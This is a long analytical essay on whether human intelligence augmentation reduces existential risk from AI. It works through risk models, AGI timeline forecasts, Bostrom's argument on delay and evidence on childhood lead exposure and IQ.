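Moving faster also shortens the world's exposure to its present dangers. Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk, also called transition risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference guide, describes state risk as the danger of being in a certain condition, so it adds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and the total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of step risk.

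Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modeled how faster technological progress affects each kind of risk. For state risk, the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, depends on the level of technology. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future years. If people pass through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast, they spend half as long in it, so that range adds half as much to *X*. Acceleration therefore raises the chance of survival, provided technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

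Their worked example starts with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year that grows by 2% a year. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress removes 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1), or about 0.011, from *X*, which raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. They also argue that a richer society would spend more on safety, because people who already consume a lot lose little by giving some of it up and have more to lose in a catastrophe.

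For transition risk, the yearly hazard depends on how fast technology is moving, and the effect of acceleration on total risk depends on how steeply the hazard rises with speed. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard, total risk stays the same because the world faces that hazard for half as long. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, the total doubles. If it multiplies the hazard by only 1.4, the total falls by about 30%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy widens the range of cases in which acceleration helps, but they do not claim that acceleration always helps.

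All of this assumes that acceleration is balanced across every technology and policy that affects risk, and the paper gives a counterexample where it is not. Technology makes the world more dangerous over time, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable that multiplies the hazard by 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If the danger from technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, then *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), about 14%. If acceleration raises the exponent to 1.5, *X* becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. A world in which augmentation speeds up AGI research but not its regulation looks more like this counterexample than the balanced case, so a donor cannot use the paper's main result to show that augmentation is safe.

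The state-risk argument applies better once a halt has begun. Each year of a halt carries some chance that a government or a company breaks it. If that chance is 2%, a halt that must last 25 years fails with probability 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. If augmented researchers solve alignment in 15 years, the probability falls to 26%. But if augmentation also makes secret research easier and doubles the yearly chance of a break to 4%, the halt fails 46% of the time even though it is ten years shorter. With these numbers, augmentation lowers the risk only if the yearly chance of a break stays below about 3.3%.

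### Clever people who want to do harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous unless people also became morally better. In their view, harming people is easier than helping them, and scientific progress puts more powerful weapons within reach of smaller groups. Once many people have the means to kill millions, even a tiny malicious minority could cause a catastrophe. They concluded that it was urgent to research moral enhancement, which would strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice.

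Raising everyone's intelligence could increase the risk of catastrophe even if only a tiny minority would cause one. If the worldwide average IQ is 100, a gain of 3 points for everyone would raise the number of people above 145 from roughly 11 million to 21 million. Suppose only people at that level could make a weapon that might end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk of such a weapon being made would rise from about 1.1% to 2.1%. The number of able people trying to stop them would also nearly double, but they would have to stop every attempt.

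The bioethicist John Harris, quoted in Slate, answers that cognitive enhancement is itself one of the most promising forms of moral enhancement. He argues that hostility to other races or religions rests on false beliefs that better reasoning can correct, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of snakes. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly links the decline in violence since the mid-twentieth century to rising IQ scores, arguing that abstract reasoning helps people see things from someone else's position.

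These answers work better for ordinary prejudice than for the rare person who wants to kill on a huge scale. The Slate essay gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the Harvard-educated mathematician who sent bombs through the post. His essays against modern technology were good enough to influence a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. The Slate essay also notes that some violent environmentalists start from true beliefs about the damage people do to nature. Persson and Savulescu were worried about the danger from the worst few people, which could rise even if average violence fell.

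Benson-Tilsen accepts that harm is easier than help but concludes, as he does about safety research, that extra brainpower should do more good than harm. He writes on the tsvibt blog that anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, whereas a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do next. Whether he is right depends on whether people can already do the harm in question. More intelligence makes knives little more dangerous, because everybody can use one, but it could greatly increase the danger from an engineered virus that only a few hundred people could make today.

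AI may make an attacker's own intelligence less important. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if capable AI hackers and virologists become widespread, they will lower the barriers to catastrophe for rogue actors. A murderer with such a system would not need to be clever, and augmented people would then matter more as defenders than as attackers. Enhancement could also reduce accidents. Slate points out that people with higher IQs die young less often, perhaps because they make fewer dangerous mistakes, though laboratory accidents may depend more on tiredness or bad management.

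Moral enhancement has serious problems of its own. To protect against rare killers, it would have to reach nearly everyone, including people who would refuse it. Developers also lack a good way to measure its success. *HIA and X-risk part 2* acknowledges that traits which are hard to measure are hard to increase, so augmentation will in practice aim at IQ. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would pose little danger if it also gained an adult's self-control. A commenter proposed a test of wisdom alongside the IQ test, but nobody has one that developers could use as a target.

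### Power among the enhanced

Benson-Tilsen wants everyone to have access to augmentation, but he concedes that this would come only after an expensive period of development. The first augmented people would therefore be a small group with unusual parents, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he considers how that could go wrong. They might form a close community that shared the same mistakes and did not check one another's reasoning. Other people might trust them too much. If the group decided that it could build AGI safely, it might persuade everyone else to let it. Parents willing to ignore objections to a controversial technology might also raise children who ignored objections to AGI.

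If the gains were moderate, augmented people would have many unaugmented rivals, which would limit their power. If 10,000 children gained 30 IQ points each, raising their average to 130, about 230 of them would score above 160. The world already has about 260,000 people at that level if its average IQ is 100, and about 12,000 if the average is 90. At Benson-Tilsen's target of 205, augmented people would have no rivals outside the group, and nobody else could easily judge whether they were right. The worry about concentrated power therefore applies mainly to strong augmentation, the kind that supporters expect to solve alignment.

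Advanced AI could concentrate power much more than augmentation could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as one of the great challenges ahead. A dictator with an obedient AI could make as many copies of it as the computers could run, whereas augmented people take twenty years to grow up, and each has a will of their own. Augmentation is therefore the smaller danger if the choice is between the two. But if a halt to AI development holds, augmented people may be the most powerful group in the world, and the fact that AI would have been more dangerous won't be reassuring.

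### What would show whether the effect is good

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen thinks augmentation lowers existential risk but is not sure. Researchers could collect much of the missing evidence before any augmented child grows up.

The most direct test of whether more capable people would raise the risk is to track where such people work now. A study could count how many winners of international mathematics and science competitions enter alignment, large AI companies and exploratory AI research. If the share entering alignment is larger than alignment's present share of AI researchers, more people like them would shift the balance towards safety. If it is smaller, they would shift it towards capabilities, unless each one contributed far more to alignment than to capabilities.

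That contribution can also be measured, at least roughly. An experimenter could give researchers of different measured ability unpublished problems from both fields, to which the experimenter already has solutions, and see in which field performance rises faster with ability. A steeper rise in alignment would support the case for strong augmentation, though the test would miss problems that appear only in an actual AGI.

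Surveys of AI researchers who have spent the same amount of time on the arguments about risk could show whether the most capable were more likely to change their work. For regulation, the useful measure is the delay between a new AI capability and a binding rule about it. If more capable legislatures and agencies do not shorten that delay, augmentation is unlikely to shorten it either.

The earliest warning would be governments and companies citing a rival's augmentation programme as a reason to build AGI sooner. The programme would then be doing harm while its first children were still in nursery school.

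## Which arrives first: AI or more capable people

Augmentation's value as protection against AI depends more on how likely AGI is to arrive in the particular years a donation affects than on any best-guess arrival date. A donor can estimate that likelihood without knowing whether AGI will arrive before augmented children grow up.

### What a head start is worth

In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, Benson-Tilsen, blogging as tsvibt, gives a formula for the value of an earlier start. Suppose a plan takes *t* years and would prevent an AI catastrophe once complete. Donors can start it in year *s*₁ or wait until year *s*₂, so it finishes in year *s*₁ + *t* or year *s*₂ + *t*. Starting earlier prevents the catastrophe only if it would have come between those two finishing dates, because even the earlier start would be too late for a catastrophe before them, and the later start would be soon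 enough for one after them.

Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that catastrophe comes by year *y* if nobody prevents it. The chance that it falls between the two finishing dates is *F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁). Nobody knows how long the plan will take, so the last step is to average over the possible durations, giving each one its probability density *f*(*t*):

value of the head start = ∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

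As a rule of thumb, speeding up the plan raises its chance of finishing before a catastrophe by the number of years saved multiplied by the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. If catastrophe had a 1% chance of falling in each of the next 100 years, saving five years would raise the plan's chance by about five percentage points, provided it finished within the century.

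In his main example, augmented people are to solve alignment, but they are too young to do so for the first 20 years after an augmentation method becomes available. They then have to complete ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each, so the plan takes about 40 years from the day the method exists. He assumes a 5% chance of catastrophe each year if none has happened yet, which brings the total chance to 50% in less than 14 years.

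| Method ready in | Instead of in | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.3 points |
| 5 years | 15 years | 4.2 points |
| 10 years | 15 years | 1.8 points |
| 10 years | 20 years | 3.2 points |

At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of getting through the 20-year wait without a catastrophe is 36%, and the chance of getting through the ten stages is 38%, so a plan whose method existed today would finish in time about 13.5% of the time. Waiting five years for the method cuts that to 10.4%, and waiting ten years cuts it to 8.1%. The difference between those last two figures is the 2.3 points in the first row. If the hazard is 3% a year instead, having the method in 10 years rather than 15 adds 3.1 points.

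A simpler version without the stages compares a plan that finishes in year 40 with one that finishes in year 50. At a 5% yearly hazard, the gain from finishing earlier is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50.

| Yearly hazard | No catastrophe by year 40 | No catastrophe by year 50 | Gain | Gain × 0.3 × 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points | 0.46 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point | 0.09 points |
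| 15% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.12 points | 0.01 points |

The last column corrects for two generous assumptions in the formula: that AGI is certain to bring catastrophe if it arrives before the plan is complete, and that a completed plan is certain to work. Tsvibt says readers should scale the results down for both. If each probability is 0.3, the five points shrink to less than half a point. Anyone who thinks alignment is probably tractable, or that brilliant people would probably fail at it too, would use even lower probabilities.

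Ten years is also a lot for a donor to cut from the plan. Finishing in year 40 rather than 41 is worth 0.64 percentage points at a 5% hazard, or 0.06 after the same correction. Even so, these amounts are not negligible, since with 8.2 billion people alive, 0.46 percentage points is an expected 38 million lives.

The formula also applies only if the plan doesn't affect when AGI arrives. That is doubtful for augmentation, because some augmented people might work on capabilities. Suppose the fast programme raises the hazard from year 20 onwards, when its first children grow up, while the slow one leaves it at 5%. A rise to 5.5% would cut the 5.2-point gain by 1.3 points, and a rise to 7.4% would eliminate it.

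### Why the long tail decides the answer

At a constant hazard of 5% a year, AGI is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years, but there is a 13% chance that it takes more than 40. All the value of a 40-year plan comes from that 13%. The tail is this long because a constant hazard assumes that nothing is learned from the years that pass without AGI, so after 39 such years the chance of AGI in the 40th is still 5%.

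Other assumptions with the same halfway point give very different answers. A forecaster might expect AGI in 13 or 14 years, with a bell-shaped uncertainty of about eight years either way, which leaves less than one chance in a thousand that it arrives after year 40. The ten-year head start is then worth about 0.05 points, a hundredth of its value under the constant hazard, although both forecasters agree on the most likely decade.

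Uncertainty about the hazard itself has the opposite effect. Suppose a donor gives 80% probability to a world in which AI is close, with a 20% chance of AGI each year, and 20% to a world in which researchers still lack some essential idea, with a 1% chance each year. The chance that AGI has arrived then reaches 50% in only a little over four years. But the head start is worth 1.3 points, more than at a constant 10% hazard, and nearly all of that value comes from the second world. Benson-Tilsen's case is strongest in this form, because it needs only a modest chance that AGI is very far off.

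He gives two reasons for that chance. He thinks today's AI systems owe most of their ability to imitating the enormous amount of human work in their training data, and that they are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. If so, their rapid gains are weak evidence of how soon they will be able to produce new ideas of their own. He also expects AI to speed up the most important kinds of AI research only slightly, because a shortage of programmers is not what limits that research. Readers can compare both claims with what AI systems have done since.

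### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. AI experts and "superforecasters", who have good records of prediction, forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

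The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, expects much faster progress and uses different milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. Another is a "top-expert-dominating" AI, the project's closest equivalent to AGI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

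Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecast again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were responding to an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

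The table uses the two groups' figures, with some guesswork, to estimate the probability that matters here, starting from the end of 2026. The estimates for the experts come from multiplying the 80% by the probability attached to each conditional date, then spreading the probability evenly between dates. The estimates for Halstead rest on the assumption that the remaining probability keeps halving every five years, as it does between 2030 and 2035 in his forecast.

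| Forecast | Milestone | Not reached after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | Gain from finishing in year 40, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in every non-physical job | 85% | 67% | 39% | 5.7 points |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead | Automated coder | 15% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An automated coder should come before AGI, so Halstead's figures understate how long he would expect AGI to take. The experts' definition probably overstates the time left, because an AI could be dangerous long before it outperformed accountants and architects at a competitive price and a panel agreed that it had. But adjusting for these definitions is unlikely to close the gap between 39% and 0.2%. A donor who gives the experts' view a weight of 10% and Halstead's 90% would estimate the gain at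 about 0.75 points, with three-quarters of it coming from the tail of the experts' forecast.

There is good reason to give the experts less than equal weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. The survey contains an example. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. When the survey opened in April, the best figure at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

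Industry leaders have also shortened their forecasts. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, now expects it in 2028 or 2029. He has admitted that he uses some urgent language to get governments' attention.

Other observers doubt the earliest dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter that usually takes fast progress seriously, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that the benchmarks behind these forecasts use tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Using OpenAI and Google data on their own use of AI, he finds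 that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than the charts imply. The length of real OpenAI tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

Naam's evidence makes a 2027 arrival less likely, but it gives much less support to a 40-year augmentation plan. If real progress ran at a quarter of the forecast speed, a milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect in one year would take four. Augmentation through children can arrive first only if AI progress stalls for decades, and five months of slow growth is weak evidence of that. Benson-Tilsen's argument that AI is missing something essential would support such a stall, so the case for augmentation depends more on his claim about new ideas than on any benchmark.

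### Can people keep pace with AI?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund hopes enhancement will let people keep pace with AI. To do so, people would have to keep improving as fast as AI does, because a single gain, however large, only postpones the date when AI overtakes them.

The AI Futures Project estimated in April that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. That rate can't be assumed to last through a childhood, since 20 years of it would mean 60 doublings. Even at a tenth of that rate, or one doubling every 40 months, task length would double six times by the time a newborn turned 20, a 64-fold increase, while her genes would stay the same.

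Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the top AI score was rising by about 15 points a year in August. Nobody has placed humans on that scale, so it can't be compared exactly with IQ. If strong augmentation were worth 30 index points, which is a pure guess, AI would make up the difference in two years, while an augmented person would take twenty years to grow up.

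Mathematics is a hard test for the claim because exceptional human ability has counted most there. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This counts against Benson-Tilsen's view that AI mainly recombines what people have already written, though a human took part and we can't tell from one proof how the ideas arose. It counts even more against the idea that a generation of brilliant children would stay competitive with AI in abstract thought.

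Alignment may be different, because much of it has no equivalent of a proof checker. People could also keep some economic role for as long as they are cheaper than AI, since a system can meet the experts' definition of AGI while costing five times as much as a human worker. A narrower version of the Fund's claim is easier to defend, namely that enhancement might keep people able to understand and judge what AI systems produce. To keep competing with AI, people would need enhancement methods that improve as quickly as AI does, and only software could plausibly do that.

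### Four orders of arrival

AGI could come within about ten years, which would leave time for only software and methods for adults to help. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032. Benson-Tilsen largely agrees about children but replies that hardly any other plan works in that case either. If alignment is as hard as he believes, five years is too short whatever donors fund, so they should think more about the futures in which their money can make a difference. His reply doesn't help a donor who thinks enough effort might solve alignment in five years, because that donor's money would be most useful if AGI comes early.

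AGI could also come late. If it has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the world has a 45% chance of reaching year 40 without it, and finishing augmentation then rather than in year 50 raises the chance of finishing before AGI by 8.2 percentage points. Supporters of augmentation can reasonably plan for this case, as long as they don't treat it as the most likely one. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, but also bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence hasn't arrived by then. Few existing plans for AI safety look 40 years ahead, which is why Benson-Tilsen thinks the field has neglected augmentation.

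Governments could gain time by slowing AI down. The most detailed recent proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calls it a wish list. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Even if the scenario went as planned, a child born at the end of 2027 would be only 12 or 13 when superintelligence arrived. This delay, one of the most ambitious proposed, is therefore at least ten years too short for augmentation through children, although ten years would be ample for software and might be enough for some adult methods.

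The value of finishing the plan sooner depends heavily on how long a halt lasts. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year in normal times and 1% during a halt that begins today. If the halt lasts ten years, finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 is worth 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 with no halt. If the halt lasts 40 years and then collapses, finishing in year 40 is worth 44 points, because the slower plan would leave the world facing the 10% hazard for ten years. If the halt lasts 60 years, both plans finish during it, and the gain falls to 6.4 points. Augmentation is most valuable when it finishes shortly before a halt would have collapsed, but nobody can know that date in advance.

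In the last order, AI that speeds up biotechnology but is not yet dangerous itself comes first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI aimed carefully at biotechnology might help researchers develop augmentation. AI can shorten research but not childhood, so the gain is larger for methods that work on adults. Suppose a method needs 20 years of research and its first users then need 20 years to grow up. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the total falls from 40 years to 25. At a 10% annual hazard, the chance of finishing in time rises from 1.5% to 7.2%. An adult method that also needed 20 years of research would be ready in five, and its chance would rise from 12% to 59%.

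Faster research also reduces how much a donor can improve the chance of finishing in time. Without AI's help, a donor who pays for ten of the 20 years of research to be done in advance raises that chance by 2.8 percentage points. With AI's help, those ten years of work would have taken only 2.5 years, so the donor adds 2.2 points. Waiting might even be sensible if AI were about to make the research cheap.

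AI may not speed up medical progress that much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doubts that AI systems close to AGI would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach large numbers of people. A brain implant or gene therapy for healthy adults would face the same delays, and probably stricter regulators, since healthy volunteers have more to lose.

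If AI became highly capable and safe before augmentation arrived, it could do the biotechnology research itself. People might still want to become more intelligent for other reasons, but they would no longer need to do so to protect against an AI catastrophe.

### Alongside AI development, or only after a halt

Benson-Tilsen thinks augmentation is worth pursuing while AI development continues, because he calculates that it has some value at any level of hazard. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt first. They argue that even in the most favourable version of Benson-Tilsen's plan, where AI less intelligent than people provides medical technology that makes some people much smarter than Einstein, those people would probably still fail to design a safe superintelligence quickly in the middle of an arms race. They think augmentation might make the problem solvable, but only for a large group with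 many years or decades to work on it, and they would not expect such a group to win a six-year race against the rest of the industry.

Judging by the forecasts, Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument. If Halstead's probabilities are roughly right, a ten-year head start on a 40-year plan is worth 0.2 points, or less than 0.02 after multiplying by 0.3 twice. If the experts are right, it is worth 5.7 points, or about 0.5 after the same correction, and augmentation without a halt has real value. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how likely it is that AGI is still decades away. The augmented people's brilliance matters much less, since it makes no difference if they arrive too late.

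The practical disagreement is narrower, because Yudkowsky and Soares want much more investment in research now, before any halt, and invite funders to contact them. If a 30-year halt began in 2030 and a method for embryos needed ten years of research, starting the research in 2030 would leave the first children 20 years old when the halt ended. Starting in 2026 would make them 24. Those four years could determine whether they have any time to work before the halt ends.

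Benson-Tilsen makes the same point more generally, arguing that if the world has only one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is as good as making a halt last a year longer. The formula gives exactly this result if the halt itself carries no risk, because both changes put one more year between the end of the plan and the catastrophe. For a donor with a million dollars, funding a working method is therefore the better purchase if it would bring the method six months closer and a campaign would add less than six months to the expected length of a halt. If no halt is in prospect, however, the campaign has to come first, because going from no halt to a 40-year halt helps far more than speeding up the plan. At a 10% hazard, such a halt raises the chance of reaching year 40 from 1.5% to 67%.

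### The cost of delay

Any plan that waits for augmented people also delays whatever good AI could do. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people afraid of superintelligence, now argues that the loss from delay is large. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them.

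His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it today with a probability *x* of killing everyone gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, without improving quality of life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

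Bostrom's simple model compares launching now with never launching, and he does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His later models allow people to wait while safety improves, and most of them favour short delays, typically of months or a few years. They favour an early launch if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because little waiting is needed. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system, so he usually advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

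On these assumptions, waiting a generation for augmented researchers is a much worse option. Bostrom mentions that Yudkowsky and Soares want "genetically engineered supergeniuses" to guide the world after a presumably very long delay. Using his figures, with an average of 40 years left and a constant death rate, the share of people now alive who would survive a wait of *T* years is e^(−*T*/40). After 25 years it is 54%. If augmented researchers then launched a perfectly safe superintelligence, the average person alive today could expect to live 40 × 0.46 + 1,400 × 0.54, or about 770 more years. Launching today gives a longer life expectancy unless the risk of catastrophe is above 45%. A 40-year wait is worthwhile only if the risk is above 61%.

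By contrast, suppose the risk is 20% and a two-year pause would halve it. The average rises from 1,120 years to about 1,200, so the pause is worthwhile. For people who put the risk at 20%, Bostrom's argument counts in favor of short pauses and against the generation-long halt that augmentation through children requires. It doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares on their own estimate, since they think catastrophe is nearly certain and a risk above 90% is well above either threshold. They disagree with Bostrom here mostly about the size of the risk and how quickly safety research can reduce it, and his arithmetic doesn't resolve either question.

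Some of Bostrom's own refinements favour waiting. People may value their tenth century less than their next decade, or care less about distant years in general, and both make a gamble with their present lives less attractive. A medical breakthrough would strengthen the case for waiting more. If people had the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds before superintelligence existed, fewer than 2% of them would die during a 25-year wait, instead of 46%. Augmented people might produce such a breakthrough, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, but if they are born after the halt begins, most of the deaths during it will come before they can help. Some readers have complained that Bostrom allows for progress against ageing without superintelligence but does not estimate how likely it is.

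The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's argument more broadly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls it a case for AI accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice about reaching AGI better than his advice about pausing once AGI is possible.

A more basic limit of Bostrom's argument is that it counts only people already alive. He says a final judgement would have to include other factors, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Counting those interests can change the conclusion sharply, because extinction would remove every later generation, while a 40-year delay would take up only a tiny part of the future. He argued in 2003 that, on this wider view, even very long delays can be right if they lower existential risk. Most donors who support augmentation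 because of existential risk already hold the wider view, so his new argument gives them little reason to change their minds. It matters more for whether a long halt could win public support, since old and seriously ill people would be giving up their own chance of a cure while they waited for children not yet born to grow up.

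## Childhood health: lead, iodine and nutrition

The oldest kind of augmentation aims to protect children from poisons and deficiencies that would lower their intelligence, whereas most proposals aim to raise people above the ability they would otherwise have had. This protection is weak augmentation, adding a few IQ points each for very many people, and nearly all its funders support it for the children's sake, not because of AI.

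### How the damage happens

A child's brain is most vulnerable while its basic structure is forming, roughly from early pregnancy to age three. Lead harms the brain partly because it is chemically similar to calcium, which nerve cells use to pass signals and form connections. Toddlers take in the most lead because they crawl on dusty floors, put their hands in their mouths, and absorb a larger share of what they swallow than adults do.

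The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormone, which controls how a fetus's brain cells grow and move into place. In the first half of pregnancy the fetus depends mostly on its mother's hormone, so a severe iodine shortage in the mother can cause permanent intellectual disability before birth. Brain cells also need iron to make signalling chemicals and the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. Iron deficiency is most common between six months and two years, after a baby has used up the iron it was born with. Too little food in those years slows the growth of the brain and the rest of the body.

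### How many IQ points lead takes away

The best-known estimate comes from Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*. They pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia from birth or infancy. Blood lead peaked at an average age of two and a half, and most of the children took an IQ test between about five and seven. After adjusting for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of the home, the researchers found that the loss followed a logarithmic curve:

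points lost = 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)

Every doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whatever the starting level. A rise from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre lowers it by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.3), while a rise from 20 to 30 lowers it by only 1.1. If this relationship is right, the first few micrograms cause most of the damage, and even lightly exposed children lose some IQ.

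In *Erratum* (2019), Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues corrected two mistakes in the data from Boston. They had used scores from only one part of the IQ test, and a conversion error had made some blood measurements 2 micrograms too high. They note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and other investigators judged the effect on the estimates to be minor.

A deeper dispute concerns which blood test to use. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the team had picked the measurement taken nearest the IQ test because it had the strongest link with IQ, and that this link might partly reflect aspects of the children's lives that the analysis had not fully controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had agreed on this rule in advance, while Ernhart was still a collaborator. In the corrected data, the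 rule would narrowly have selected lead in early childhood instead, but the team kept the later measurement because it gave a more precise estimate. The original analysis gave very similar results with either measurement, so the choice matters less than Ernhart's concern about other causes. Van Landingham (2020), whose contact address is at the consultancy Ramboll, raises the same concern about estimates at low doses.

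*How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning* (Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, 2023) combined 286 estimates from 47 studies of IQ, reading and mathematics. On average, children scored 0.23 standard deviations lower for each 2.7-fold increase in blood lead (one natural log unit). The figure fell to 0.15 after accounting for publication bias and for whether studies had controlled for parents' education and family income. Further adjustments, meant to fit the estimate to reading and mathematics in poorer countries, gave the paper's benchmark of 0.12. That is equivalent to 1.8 IQ points per log unit, two-thirds of the pooled estimate from 2005.

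The benchmark is often used but imprecise. Its standard error is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.08. The 0.15 figure is much more precise, so the uncertainty is mainly about how to apply the result to poorer countries.

Natural experiments help because they compare children whose exposure differed for reasons unrelated to their parents. Crawfurd and colleagues convert results from a programme that removed lead from homes in Rhode Island to 0.13 standard deviations per log unit, close to their benchmark. Their research institute, the Center for Global Development, later compared the benchmark with two new studies. In parts of Mexico where lead pollution had risen, the benchmark predicted a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, and the measured loss was 0.05 to 0.09. In Kenya the predicted loss was 0.06 to 0.11, and the measured loss was 0.05. Both results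 fall below the predicted range, at a little over half of its midpoint, though the institute calls the match very close. A reasonable range for the true effect is therefore 1 to 2.7 IQ points per log unit.

The IQ loss from lead seems to last into adulthood. Reuben and colleagues (2017) studied people from Dunedin, New Zealand, where leaded petrol exposed rich and poor families alike. They found that people with 5 micrograms per decilitre more lead in their blood at age 11 scored 1.6 IQ points lower at age 38, after allowing for their mothers' IQ and their social background.

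Average blood lead across 34 poorer countries is 5.3 micrograms, against about 0.5 among American children. Closing that gap would add 4.2 IQ points per child at the benchmark, and between 2.4 and 6.4 over the whole range. The World Bank puts the worldwide loss in 2019 at 765 million IQ points, 95% of it in low- and middle-income countries. With about 140 million births a year, that is five or six points per child, near the top of the range. MDedge reports that many countries have no blood measurements, so the estimate relies on modelling.

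### Paint, spices and cookware

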